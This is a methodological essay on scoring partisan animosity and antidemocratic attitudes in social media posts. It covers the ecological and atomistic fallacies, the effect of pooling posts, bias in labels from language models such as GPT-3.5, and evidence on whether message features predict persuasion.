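Specialists expected otherwise. Voelkel and colleagues asked 98 academics and 51 practitioners to forecast the effects. The academics' forecasts implied a correlation of .46 between animosity and violence, and the practitioners' implied .51. Between undemocratic practices and violence, the academics' forecasts implied .54 and the practitioners' .73, while the actual correlation was .27. Voelkel and colleagues conclude that animosity isn't a single cause of all these attitudes.

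They do find it linked to support for undemocratic candidates. They suggest that people may judge an undemocratic act by their own party without thinking much about the other party. But refusing to vote for their own candidate helps the other party, which is harder to accept for people who dislike that party.

### Which attitudes occur together in posts

Piccardi and colleagues had eight yes-or-no labels for each political post that X recommended to their participants. They used principal component analysis to look for a few combinations of labels that account for most of the differences between posts. The labels fell into the three groups in the table.

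In people, support for undemocratic candidates is most closely related to support for undemocratic practices, and the two are also grouped together in posts. Its relationship with the animosity group is different, because it moves with animosity in people but belongs to a separate group in posts. Its average correlation with the four attitudes in the animosity group is .54 in the treatment data, which would be enough to place it with them.

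Support for violence differs more clearly between people and posts. In the treatment data, its correlations with the other seven attitudes average .02, so it groups with none of them, but in posts it groups with support for undemocratic practices and candidates. Opposition to bipartisan cooperation is separate from the four attitudes in the animosity group in posts, but in the treatment data its correlations with them average .56, almost the same as the .59 average among those four.

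### How much of the difference comes from the method

The wording of the prompts probably explains part of the practices group. Piccardi and colleagues' prompts for undemocratic practices and undemocratic candidates contain the same list of examples, which includes encouraging political violence. A post that reads "If the count goes against us, we should stop it by force" therefore fits the prompts for practices and violence, and a model could easily answer yes for candidates too, although the post names no candidate. None of Jia and colleagues' four survey statements about undemocratic practices mentions violence, so respondents could support prosecuting journalists without seeming to support violence.

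How often each label occurs can also produce groups. Suppose that 2 percent of posts support violence, 40 percent express animosity, and every post that supports violence also expresses animosity. The correlation between the two labels is then only

(.02 − .02 × .40) / √(.02 × .98 × .40 × .60) ≈ .17,

even though violence never occurs without animosity. Two labels that each occur in 2 percent of posts reach .49 if they share just half of their posts. Rare labels therefore tend to end up with other rare labels, and common labels with common ones. The frequencies in this example are invented, but the three most common labels in Piccardi and colleagues' data (social distance, biased evaluation of facts and animosity) are all in the same group.

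Another weakness is that the labels come from GPT-3.5. In the earlier study, even the newer GPT-4 agreed poorly with human coders on undemocratic practices and candidates. If GPT-3.5 tends to answer yes to several prompts whenever a post sounds hostile, the groups partly reflect that tendency. Human coders could test this by labelling a sample of the posts, with each coder judging only one attitude so that their impression of one couldn't influence their rating of another.

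The figures for people are also uncertain, because each correlation rests on only 25 treatments. A standard 95 percent interval for the .25 between animosity and undemocratic practices runs from about −.16 to .59, which overlaps widely with the interval of about .21 to .78 for the .56 between animosity and undemocratic candidates. The low figures for violence may also be partly due to poor reliability in distinguishing the treatments. No treatment lowered support for violence by more than 2.8 points, and if the participants outside the main control group were divided about evenly, each estimated effect on violence has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points. Error of that size would weaken any real correlation but would be unlikely to reduce a strong one to −.02. Voelkel and colleagues also found similar patterns among Democrats and Republicans and among strong and weak partisans.

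A larger difficulty is that one set of figures shows which attitudes change together when researchers try to change them, while the other shows which labels occur together in unaltered texts. Two attitudes can be correlated across people because both come from a strong party identity, even if a particular treatment affects only one of them. Voelkel and colleagues report some evidence of such shared sources. People who identified more strongly with their party scored higher on seven of the eight attitudes. More conservative people scored higher on six but lower on social distance and support for violence.

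Researchers could make a closer comparison in two ways. They could edit posts, for example by removing an insult and leaving the argument intact, and record which of the eight labels change together, which would be the nearest equivalent of a treatment effect. Or they could correlate people's survey answers directly. Piccardi and colleagues are well placed to do this because their participants answered questions on all eight attitudes before the experiment, and the system labelled the posts in those participants' feeds. For now, the data give good reason to doubt that the attitudes are related in posts as they are in people, especially for violence, but they don't show how much the relationships differ.

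### Why an attitude can be common in people and rare in posts

Posts and people differ more clearly in how common the attitudes are. In Voelkel and colleagues' control group, support for undemocratic candidates averaged 52.5 out of 100, about twice the average for undemocratic practices. In Jia and colleagues' test set, coders gave 99 percent of posts a 1, the lowest possible rating, on this attitude. Across all eight attitudes, an average of 79 percent of posts got a 1, which works out to about 73 percent for the six other than undemocratic practices and candidates.

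The two numbers are on different scales. An average of 52.5 is close to the midpoint and doesn't mean that 52.5 percent of people support such candidates, whereas a 1 means no sign of the attitude. The survey answers also come from ordinary partisans, while the posts come from popular political pages. But a gap this wide probably has a more basic cause in the information the survey gives respondents.

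The survey question describes how a candidate has violated democratic principles and then asks about the vote. A post rarely contains both parts. "Vote for Smith on Tuesday, she'll fix our roads" expresses support for an undemocratic candidate if Smith has rejected a lawful election result, and ordinary support if she hasn't. A coder who works from the text alone can't tell which, and has to give it a 1.

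Such candidates aren't rare in American politics. Voelkel and colleagues note that nearly 300 people who denied or questioned the 2020 result won Republican nominations in 2022, and that more than 170 of them won office. Jia and colleagues collected their posts in January 2023, just after that election, partly from the pages of candidates and politicians. Some of the posts may have come from these officeholders, and many of the people who liked those posts may have held the attitude the survey measures, but the score for a post about roads, for example, couldn't reflect that attitude.

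The order of the other attitudes changes too. Social distance ranks fifth of the eight in the survey, with an average of 30.7, well below social distrust at 53.5. In Piccardi and colleagues' posts, social distance is among the three most common labels and distrust isn't. The survey averages suggest that Americans distrust people in general more than they mind having friends in the other party, which is the opposite of what a reader would conclude by taking label frequencies as a guide to public opinion.

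### What a sum of eight scores means

Both scoring systems add up the eight ratings or answers. *Toward a taxonomy of multidimensional constructs* (Law, Wong and Mobley, 1998) distinguishes three ways a construct can relate to its parts, and the sum means something different in each.

In their latent model, the parts are signs of one underlying cause. If that model applied here, the sum of the eight attitudes would estimate a single underlying hostility to democracy, just as the average of several survey questions estimates one attitude. Losing one of the eight would make the estimate less precise but wouldn't change what it estimates. The treatment data are evidence against the model for people, because support for violence didn't move with the other attitudes, as it should have if they shared one cause. The three groups are evidence against it for posts.

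In the aggregate model, the parts make up the construct, as prices make up a cost-of-living index. *Formative and Reflective Models* describes the same contrast in terms of cause: in a composite, the parts cause the total. The parts don't have to correlate, so neither set of data rules this model out. But dropping a part changes what the total measures, and someone has to justify the weights. Chan's additive model also needs justification, and the evidence for a simple sum is that it predicts what it should.

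Attitudes with equal weights can also have very unequal effects on a total. With the standard deviations from Voelkel and colleagues' control group, undemocratic practices and undemocratic candidates would supply 25 percent of the variance in a sum of people's eight scores, if one ignores the correlations between them. That is the share expected from two attitudes out of eight. In Jia and colleagues' test set, leaving both out would have lowered at least 195 or so of the 200 totals by exactly two points and kept those posts in the same order. The total that ranks the posts is in practice a sum of six attitudes, and the two that barely affect the order are among the three that Voelkel and colleagues call antidemocratic.

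Piccardi and colleagues' cut-off of four has a similar effect, because a post can reach it with the four animosity attitudes alone but not with the three in the practices group. A post that supports an undemocratic practice, partisan violence and an undemocratic candidate, but shows none of the other attitudes, scores 3 and doesn't count as AAPA. The system also moved AAPA posts further down the feed the higher they scored, which treats a score of 8 as twice as serious as a score of 4, whichever attitudes produced it.

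Law and colleagues' remaining option is a profile, which keeps the parts separate and describes each case by the pattern across them. This option best suits the evidence on people. The treatment that warned of democratic collapse lowered support for undemocratic practices by 4.7 points but raised support for partisan violence by 2.3. Adding the two effects gives a fall of 2.4 points, the same total as for a treatment that lowered support for undemocratic practices by 2.4 points and left support for violence unchanged.

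## What can scores on posts tell us about their authors or about a population?

Even if the eight attitudes were related in posts exactly as they are in people, a post's score would describe only the post. Researchers often want to know whether the author dislikes the other party or whether a region is becoming more hostile. To answer those questions, they have to change the unit of analysis from posts to authors or regions, and sociologists have known since 1950 that such changes can lead to seriously wrong conclusions.

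### Robinson's census data

Sociologists in the first half of the twentieth century often correlated the characteristics of areas, such as crime rates and income, because they had no data on individuals. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), Robinson used the 1930 US census, which had data on both areas and individuals, to calculate the same two correlations across the nine census divisions, the 48 states, and 97 million people aged ten and over.

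| Characteristics | Divisions | States | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black and being illiterate | .946 | .773 | .203 |
| Being foreign-born and being illiterate | −.619 | −.526 | .118 |

About 16 percent of Black Americans were illiterate, compared with 3 percent of white Americans. Despite this large gap, the correlation among individuals is only about a fifth of the correlation among divisions. For immigrants, the two correlations have opposite signs. About 10 percent of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3 percent of people born in the country, yet divisions with more immigrants had less illiteracy, because immigrants had mostly settled where illiteracy was low. Both correlations are also stronger for divisions than for states, so the result depends partly on where the boundaries are.

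We can't tell from an area's totals which people have which characteristics. New England had 76,000 Black residents and 244,000 illiterate residents. From those totals alone, the number of Black residents who were illiterate could have been anywhere from zero to 76,000. It was actually about 4,000.

The ecological fallacy is to infer a relation among individuals from a relation among groups. The reverse error is the atomistic fallacy, which Idrovo (2011), in *Three Criteria for Ecological Fallacy*, calls the individualistic fallacy. For example, immigrants in Robinson's data were more often illiterate, but it would be wrong to infer that divisions with more immigrants had more illiteracy. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* criticises epidemiologists for concluding from Robinson that correlations among individuals are always closer to the truth. For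 a question about divisions, the right figure is the correlation among divisions, which is −.619.

### Posts and their authors

The same thing can happen with posts, because an author's posts form a group. Covariance measures how far two characteristics rise and fall together, and dividing it by their two standard deviations gives the correlation. When several authors have written the same number of posts each, the covariance splits exactly into two parts:

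covariance across all posts = covariance of the authors' averages + average covariance within authors.

In the invented example below, three authors wrote three posts each. Every post has two scores, the first for hostility to the other party and the second for distrust of people in general.

| Author | Calm day | Ordinary day | Bad day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1, 3 | 4, 6 | 7, 9 | 4, 6 |
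| Ben | 2, 2 | 5, 5 | 8, 8 | 5, 5 |
| Cal | 3, 1 | 6, 4 | 9, 7 | 6, 4 |

All three authors express more hostility and more distrust on bad days. Each author's hostility and distrust scores lie 3 points below, at, and 3 points above the author's average, so the covariance within authors is (9 + 0 + 9) / 3 = 6. But Cal, whose posts are the most hostile on average, expresses the least distrust on average. The covariance of the three authors' averages is (−1 + 0 − 1) / 3 = −0.67, and their correlation is −1. Across all nine posts, the total covariance is 5.33, which gives a correlation of .80.

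The split can also be written with correlations:

r(posts) = ηₓ·ηᵧ·r(authors) + √(1 − ηₓ²)·√(1 − ηᵧ²)·r(within authors).

Here ηₓ² is the share of the variance in hostility that lies between authors, and ηᵧ² is the same share for distrust. Both are 10 percent in the example, so the correlation is .1 × (−1) + .9 × 1 = .80. The equation is Robinson's, rearranged and with authors in place of areas. When authors' averages differ little, the correlation across posts depends almost entirely on how posts vary within authors, and the correlation across authors' averages could take any value.

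### Which error is which

Concluding from the .80 correlation that more hostile authors are also more distrustful is an atomistic fallacy, while concluding from the −1 correlation that more hostile posts are less distrustful is an ecological fallacy. Many doubtful uses of post scores involve neither fallacy.

| Inference | Error, if it fails |
|---|---|
| Regions with more hostile posts have more support for violence, so people who write hostile posts support violence more. | Ecological fallacy |
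| Hostile posts tend to express distrust, so authors with more hostile posts are more distrustful on average. | Atomistic fallacy |
| This post scores high for animosity, so its author dislikes the other party. | Invalid measurement: the score doesn't capture the author's attitude |
| Hostile posts became more common this month, so the public became more hostile. | Unrepresentative sample, invalid measurement, or both |
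| People who are more anxious are also more depressed, so a person gets more depressed when their anxiety rises. | Same form as the ecological fallacy, with people as the groups and occasions as their members |

The anxiety example comes from Kurz (2019), *Individuals are not small groups, II*. Kurz notes that clinical psychologists often discuss the link as a fact about individuals, although much of the evidence comes from comparing different people at one time.

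Judging an author by the score of a single post assumes that the author's attitude produced that score, which is a claim about validity. This inference is easy to mistake for an ecological fallacy because it applies a scale made for people to something else, but an ecological fallacy starts from a correlation among groups. The term "ecological fallacy" has also come to be used loosely in other fields. *Geography, inequities, and the social determinants of health in transplantation* describes it as shorthand for any concern about area-level measures.

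The distinction matters because researchers need different evidence to avoid each error. They could settle an ecological inference with data on individuals. For a claim about one author, they need that author's own answers, and for a claim about the public, they need to know how people who post differ from those who don't.

### Can group data tell us anything about individuals?

Robinson concluded that correlations among areas cannot substitute for correlations among individuals. The main reply is that group data limit what can be true of individuals, and that further assumptions can narrow the range. In New England, if all 76,000 Black residents had been illiterate, the remaining 168,000 illiterate residents would have been white, or 2.5 percent of white residents. If no Black resident had been illiterate, the white rate would have been 3.7 percent. The white rate therefore had to be between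 2.5 and 3.7 percent, and it was 3.6 percent. The Black rate could have been anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, so the group data don't limit it.

In *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (1997), the political scientist Gary King combined such limits with a statistical model. The basic model treats the rates in different areas as draws from one distribution and assumes that they are unrelated to the make-up of the area. If that holds, areas with informative limits help to estimate the rates in the others. Robinson's data on immigrants show how the assumption can fail. If immigrants and natives each had the same illiteracy rate everywhere, divisions with more immigrants would have had more illiteracy. They had less, so the rates must have varied with the number of immigrants. The statistician David Freedman and colleagues objected that King's diagnostic checks couldn't reliably tell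 accurate estimates from bad ones.

Researchers still infer patterns among individuals from group data because data that link individuals' characteristics to their outcomes often don't exist, as *Assessing and adjusting for bias in ecological analysis using multiple sample datasets* (2025) explains. Group totals can limit what could be true of individuals, but with posts those limits tend to disappear because one person can write many. The 244,000 cases of illiteracy in New England were 244,000 people, whereas 244,000 hostile posts from a county could come from that many people or from a few hundred.

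### What authors felt and what readers saw

A more direct way to learn about authors is to ask them. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023) did this on Twitter in 2020. They used a classifier to find tweets about contentious American politics that almost certainly expressed moral outrage, a mixture of anger and disgust at a perceived wrong, and others that almost certainly didn't. Within 15 minutes they messaged the authors and asked how outraged and how happy they had felt while writing, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very). Democrats and Republicans then read the tweets without names or pictures and rated the authors' feelings on the same scale.

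Readers saw more outrage in tweets than their authors reported. The gap was 0.59 points in the first study, with 133 authors and 110 readers, and 0.58 in the second, with 200 authors and 190 readers. The gap was 0.62 when 350 new readers rated the second set of tweets. Happiness ratings showed no reliable gap. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks…"*, found that a processing error had duplicated observations in these three studies, but reproduced the results after correcting it.

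The gap varies widely between tweets, so researchers can't correct for it by subtracting 0.6 points from every rating, and ranking authors by readers' ratings could put them in the wrong order. For a later experiment, Brady and colleagues selected tweets with large gaps. The people who wrote these tweets had reported almost no outrage, about 1.2 on average, while readers had rated their outrage at about 5.3. Because the tweets were selected this way, the figures show how large the error can be, but not its typical size. Overall, readers' ratings correlated with authors' reports.

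It isn't clear whether the authors or the readers were wrong. Authors may write more angrily than they feel because outrage attracts likes and shares. Some may also have calmed down before answering, since the median reply took 106 minutes in the first study and 25 in the second. But the gaps were larger for readers who used social media more for political news, with a correlation of about .2, which suggests that readers' expectations played a part. Brady and colleagues say they can't fully separate the two explanations.

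A coder or language model has only the text of a post, so the score can accurately describe what the post expresses and still overstate what the author felt. Outrage is also a passing emotion, so even a perfect measure of the author's outrage wouldn't show whether they have a lasting dislike of the other party.

The authors who answered were also a small minority. Only 12 percent of the users found in the first study and 19 percent in the second accepted messages from strangers, and only 6 and 16 percent of the users the researchers could message replied. Those who replied were at most about 1 and 3 percent of the users whose tweets the researchers had collected. Brady and colleagues found slightly less outrage in these authors' earlier tweets than in those of comparison groups, which makes it less likely that they had recruited unusually angry people.

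### A few authors can write most of the posts

Posts are also a very uneven sample of people. Brady and colleagues cite research in which a politically extreme minority produces most of the political content people see. They also cite a 2021 Pew Research Center report, according to which 70 percent of American social media users never or rarely post about political or social issues.

Suppose that 5 of 100 users write 38 hostile posts each and the other 95 write two calm posts each. Each group produces 190 posts, so half of all posts are hostile although only 5 percent of users have written one. Researchers can correct for this by calculating the share of each author's posts that are hostile and averaging those shares, which gives 5 percent. This doesn't correct for people who never post, because they have no score.

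### Pooling one author's posts

An author's average score should be a better guide to the author than the score of any one post, because a misread joke or a bad day matters less among hundreds of posts. Three studies have compared people's pooled text with their own questionnaire answers. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) made this comparison for 2,321 Facebook users as a side analysis. *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness with social media text data* (Bonner, Cho and colleagues, 2026) covered 2,644 Facebook users, each with at least 500 words of posts. *Different Affordances on Facebook and SMS Text Messaging Do Not Impede Generalization* (Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, 2023) had only 120 participants but much more text from each, with a median of 12,800 words per person on Facebook.

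| Study | What the questionnaire measured | Correlation with the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Jaidka and colleagues | Well-being | .04 for a list of positive words; below .25 for trained models |
| Bonner and colleagues | Having an interesting life; happiness; meaning in life | .21; .27; .29 |
| Liu and colleagues | Depression; life satisfaction; stress | .36; .21; .21 |

A correlation of .29 provides some information, but very little about any one person. If both scores follow bell curves, someone predicted to be in the upper half has about a 59 percent chance of scoring in the upper half on the questionnaire, compared with 50 percent for a guess. Error in the questionnaire explains hardly any of this weakness, because its reliability is .85 and even a perfectly reliable version would correlate at only about .31. In Bonner and colleagues' study, adding text to age, gender, income and education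 improved the prediction only for having an interesting life.

From the same Facebook posts, Liu and colleagues' models estimated participants' ages with a correlation of .68 and guessed gender correctly for 91 percent of them. Psychological states seem much harder to infer from posts than demographic characteristics.

None of these studies covers the eight attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues scored posts from participants' feeds, which other people had written. To learn whether AAPA scores reflect authors' attitudes, researchers would have to score participants' own posts and compare the scores with the participants' own answers.

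A low correlation between questionnaire scores and post scores doesn't show which measure is less accurate, and it might be the questionnaire. *In-Group Love, Out-Group Hate* (2024) points out that respondents interpret survey questions in their own ways and that results differ between online and in-person surveys, so it estimates partisan feeling from the stances people take in online discussions. But those stances show how people behave in discussions, and researchers would still need evidence that the behaviour comes from partisan feeling and not, for example, from a wish to impress their own side.

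### A poor score for a post, a good score for a day

A community's average score can be far more accurate than the scores of its individual members. Pellert, Metzler and colleagues (2022), in *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions*, ran a mood survey on the website of the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* for 20 days in November 2020 and collected 268,128 answers. They compared each day's share of positive answers with the average emotional tone of that day's posts in the newspaper's forum, using 452,013 posts in total. The two measures had a correlation of .93 (95 percent interval .82 to .97), and their day-to-day changes also matched well.

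The correlation was .63 for tweets by Austrian users, most of whom had probably not taken the survey. It rose to .90 when the researchers compared each day's survey with the next day's tweets, but they chose that delay after seeing the data.

A measure can be nearly useless for a single post and still be excellent for a day's average. Suppose that the community's mood varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.05, while individual posts vary around their day's mood with a standard deviation of 1. As a measure of the day's mood, a single post then has a reliability of .05² / (.05² + 1²) = .0025 and a correlation of .05 with that mood. The forum had about 22,600 posts a day. Averaging that many independent posts reduces the error variance from 1 to 1/22,600, so the daily average has a reliability of .98 and a correlation of .99 with the day's mood. Pellert, Metzler and colleagues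 (2021) make the same point in the preprint of their study, comparing such averages to "macroscopes" built from measurements that may be noisy for single posts.

The .93 correlation is across 20 days, so it doesn't show that a person who wrote a gloomy post was feeling gloomy. Inferring that would be an ecological fallacy in the strict sense, with days as the groups.

### When pooling makes no difference

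Jaidka and colleagues used over a billion tweets from 2009 to 2015 to estimate well-being in 1,208 US counties and compared the estimates with 1.73 million answers to Gallup surveys. Two popular methods count words that psychologists or paid raters have judged to be positive. People in counties that scored higher on these methods tended to report *lower* life satisfaction, with correlations of −.21 and −.27.

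A few very common words caused much of the problem. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of the positive words in one list, and people in poorer, less satisfied counties used them more. Removing three words from that list changed its correlation with happiness from −.13 to .13, and removing 15 words from the other list changed its correlation from −.07 to .16.

This is a recent parallel to Robinson's example of immigrants. The first list's correlation with well-being was weakly positive (.04) among individual Facebook users but negative among counties. Concluding from the county data that people who write "love" are less satisfied with life would be an ecological fallacy. The original mistake was the reverse, assuming that because "love" usually makes a sentence more positive, a county with more such sentences is happier.

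Pooling can't repair this kind of error. A post's score can be broken down as

score = true level in the group + bias for that group + random error.

Averaging enough posts removes the random error from a group's score but not the bias. If the bias is the same in every group, it doesn't affect comparisons between them. The bias was probably nearly constant in Austria, where much the same people wrote in the same forum for 20 days. Between American counties it varied with region and income, so pooling a billion tweets made the estimates more precise but left them biased. Pellert and colleagues suggest that the two cases also differ because daily mood changes fast while life satisfaction hardly changes. But pooling also failed for one measure in their own study. Forum scores based on a German list of negative words had a correlation of .03 with the survey, perhaps because users complained in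 Austrian dialect that the list doesn't include.

Researchers can avoid the problem by training a model directly on the survey results. Jaidka and colleagues' model of this kind reached correlations of .51 to .64 with the Gallup measures. The World Happiness Report (2023) reports .54 for a similar comparison with life satisfaction in government surveys, against .35 for a county's income alone. These forecasts are useful, but any word that is more common in prosperous counties helps such a model predict, even if the word has nothing to do with feeling satisfied. Controlling for income and education removed most of the correlation for many of the methods. The model's output for a single post would therefore have no clear meaning.

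Bias is especially troublesome for rare attitudes. In Jia and colleagues' test, GPT-4 marked at least a quarter of the posts in which coders found no support for undemocratic practices as showing signs of it. If the coders were right, 1 percent of posts really show the attitude, and the model finds all of those, it will report 1 + .25 × 99 = 25.75 percent. Scoring more posts won't correct this error. On a platform that tracked this figure, a doubling of real support to 2 percent would raise it by only 0.75 points. A week of angrier posts that increased false alarms from 25 to 27 percent would raise it by about 2 points, even if real support stayed the same.

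Posts are also rarely independent, although the calculation for the Austrian forum assumed they were. If each author writes m posts whose errors correlate at ρ, n posts reduce the error only as much as n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ) independent posts would. With ten posts per author and a correlation of .3, the forum's 22,600 daily posts would count as about 6,100. That is still plenty for a national average but could be too few if researchers divide the posts among small regions.

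### Limiting the claim to what posts express

Some researchers now avoid these problems by making narrower claims. Xu (2026), in *AI-inferred expressed well-being and collective-action discourse*, scored 364,118 tweets from before, during and after climate campaigns such as Earth Day. The share of posts with happy language was 9 percentage points higher during campaigns than before them (95 percent interval 1.3 to 16.7), but the difference was no longer significant after correcting for multiple tests. Xu calls this a change in "expressed" happiness and states the unit of analysis for each estimate. A campaign can change who posts, or which organisations are visible, without making anyone happier. Retweets are even weaker evidence of feelings, because a retweet copies the original words and so gets the same score whatever the person sharing it felt.

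Deng and Li (2026), in *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text Using the Word Embedding Projection Approach*, use data from 177,829 users of a Chinese fitness app to score posts for constructs such as commitment to a goal. They describe the scores as showing how strongly the language reflects the construct, not as direct observations of a state of mind. They then test predictive validity by checking whether the scores predict how long users exercise afterwards, which doesn't require observing a state of mind. Their reasoning still assumes that a user's commitment causes the words, as an attitude is supposed to cause survey answers, but a user without that commitment could write the same words to impress followers.

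Even modestly worded claims depend on who is posting. In *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)*, a review of twenty years of social media research, Saha and Chandrasekharan (2026) stress that researchers with very large datasets must still specify whose behaviour they have observed. By that standard, Piccardi and colleagues' finding that a little under a third of political posts counted as AAPA describes their participants' feeds. It doesn't estimate the share of authors who hold the attitudes, because one author may have written many of the posts, or the share of Americans who do, because most Americans rarely post about politics.

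## Does a post's score predict its effect on someone who reads it?

Platforms usually move hostile posts down the feed more because of their effect on readers than because of what they reveal about their authors. This relies on the assumption that posts with higher scores tend to cause larger changes in readers' own levels of the attitude being scored. For example, a post that scores 3 for partisan animosity should on average leave readers colder towards the other party than a post that scores 1. The scores could predict this effect even if they were useless for judging authors, but perfect agreement between coders and models on what every post expresses would not guarantee that they do.

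### The experiment that would test it

The direct test needs many posts. Researchers would draw a few hundred from the feeds where the ranking will operate, score each one, and show each participant a single post chosen at random. A comparison group would see a neutral post, such as one about gardening. Everyone would then answer the original survey questions, which gives an effect for each post j:

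effectⱼ = average attitude of people who saw post j − average attitude of people who saw the neutral post.

The researchers would then check whether the scores predict the effects:

effectⱼ = a + b·scoreⱼ + uⱼ.

The effect rises by b survey points for each extra point of score, and the claim is that b is above zero. The term uⱼ covers everything else about the post that affects readers, such as its topic, its humour or its author's fame.

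Every post has a score for each of the eight attitudes and an effect on each of those attitudes in its readers. The score for social distrust should predict changes in distrust better than it predicts changes in animosity. If all eight scores predicted only changes in animosity, they would all be measures of hostility.

A positive b would justify using the score as a predictor, but it wouldn't show that the attitude in the post causes the change. Even though readers are assigned to posts at random, high-scoring posts may also be about more upsetting events, and those events could cause the change instead.

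Without random assignment, even the direction of causation is unclear. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) relates changes in people's attitudes to the strategies that language models used in conversation with them. Attitudes moved more where the model called for action (an estimate of 0.38) and less where it argued (−0.33). But a model may argue more when people resist, so the arguing may be a result of the resistance rather than its cause.

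### Why one post per condition isn't enough

A cheaper experiment would compare one high-scoring post with one low-scoring post. Let τ be the standard deviation of uⱼ, σ the standard deviation of the attitude among readers, and n the number of readers per post. The measured difference between the two posts then has a variance of

2τ² + 2σ²/n.

Adding readers shrinks the second part but not the first, because the two posts still differ in many ways besides their scores. Suppose that high-scoring posts raise animosity by half a point more than low-scoring ones on average, and that τ is 1 point. Even with unlimited readers, there is a 36 percent chance of picking a pair in which the high-scoring post has the smaller effect.

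With K posts and N readers in each condition, the variance of the estimated difference between conditions is 2τ²/K + 2σ²/N. If σ is 20 points, an experiment with 100 posts and 20,000 readers per condition has a standard error of about 0.24 points and would detect the half-point difference only about half the time. Asking participants about the attitude beforehand would raise the chance of detection to about 77 percent if their earlier answers cut the unexplained spread from 20 points to 12.

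Researchers have used models of this kind on political arguments. *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) reanalyses an experiment with 336 arguments and 13,268 comparisons between pairs of them. The original model included a separate term for each argument, which plays the same role as uⱼ. Participants said which argument they found more persuasive, but nobody measured whether the arguments changed their minds.

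### Judged and actual persuasiveness

Designers of health campaigns often rely on such judgements, because asking an audience to rate several messages is much cheaper than measuring what each one does. Daniel O'Keefe, who studies persuasion, reviewed 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had both ratings and measured effects. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58 percent of the pairs, which was not significantly better than chance. Across 35 studies, the average rank correlation between ratings and effects was −.05.

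In *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007), Dillard, Weber and Vail seemed to find the opposite. They combined 40 results, found a correlation of .41 between ratings of perceived effectiveness and attitude, and concluded that the ratings are valuable for planning campaigns. O'Keefe objects that this is a correlation across people, while planning a campaign requires a correlation across messages. A smoker who already plans to quit tends to find any antismoking ad convincing and is also more likely to quit later. Ratings and quitting would therefore correlate even if the ads had no effect.

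*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* cites newer evidence on the other side, a randomised study by Ma and colleagues in which vaping-prevention ads that participants found more persuasive at the start led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later. This answers O'Keefe if people assigned better-rated ads ended up less susceptible, but not if the study compared people who rated the same ads differently.

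*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reports a set of experiments run during the pandemic. Participants first rated many short messages, and several scored as more persuasive than a control message. The researchers then tested four messages on separate groups. All four raised people's intentions to follow public health guidelines compared with seeing no message, but across three studies none consistently did better than a standard public health message. One beat the standard message in one study but not in a nearly identical study about two weeks later. If the researchers had compared the messages only with no message, all four would have looked successful, so the test for posts needs a neutral post as its baseline.

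Asking people how persuasive a message is does not work well, but measuring their attitudes after they have read it seems to. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* draws on another of O'Keefe's reviews, which covers 317 studies that compared two messages. Where researchers had measured both attitudes and behaviour, the same message did better on both in 49 of 60 comparisons, or 82 percent. For intentions and behaviour, the figure was 102 of 109, or 94 percent. According to a simulation in the same article, agreement this high implies correlations of at least .85 between a message's effects on what people report and on what they do.

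A content score is also a judgement about a text, although coders who look for name-calling aren't trying to guess how the text affects readers. O'Keefe's results make it unwise to assume that such a score predicts effects, though they don't rule it out.

### Do coded features predict effects?

The closest large study to the full test is about campaign ads. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had commissioned in 2018 and 2020. The experiments tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 people and measured how each ad changed their voting intentions. The researchers also had assistants code each ad's features, including its tone, speaker, use of evidence and the emotion it tried to arouse, and then checked whether these features predicted the ad's effect.

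| Elections | Average effect of an ad (percentage points) | Standard deviation of true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, congressional and other non-presidential | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 2020, congressional and other non-presidential | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Some ads clearly work better than others, since the standard deviations of their effects are roughly half the average effects. But the coded features explained very little of this variation. Features associated with stronger effects in the 2018 non-presidential races were not associated with them in the 2020 non-presidential races.

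Effects this similar are also hard to tell apart. With at most about 800 respondents per ad, and a standard deviation of about 50 points for a yes-or-no vote, the effect of one ad has a standard error of about 1.8 points before any adjustment for earlier views. That is more than three times the true spread in the 2020 non-presidential races. Even a score that matched the true effects perfectly would correlate with the measured ones at only about .27. This noise lowers the correlation without biasing b, and researchers can correct for it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) does so when relating the persuasive effect of AI conversations to how much information they contain. It first estimates an effect for each prompt given to the models, then fits a second model that accounts for the uncertainty of those estimates.

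The pattern extends beyond political ads. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) summarises many meta-analyses of such choices. In a typical meta-analysis, the average difference in persuasiveness between two options was equivalent to a correlation of about .10. The 95 percent prediction intervals, which estimate where the next study's result would fall, included both positive and negative values. A feature that makes messages more persuasive on average may therefore make the next message less persuasive.

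The effects of posts might be easier to predict than those of ads. Professionals made the ads to win votes, so the ads probably differ less from one another than a furious post differs from a friendly one. Larger differences in content could produce larger differences in effect, but finding out would require measuring the effects of posts.

### Can people or language models forecast effects?

If coded features don't predict effects, a person or a language model might do better by judging the whole message. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested people's predictions in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, using 172 messages on 21 issues, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt. The messages came from sources such as voter guides and politicians' social media accounts, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than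 public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). The researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people to read either messages on three of the issues or none, then asked for their opinions. Separately, 1,524 political professionals and 21,247 members of the public predicted the effects.

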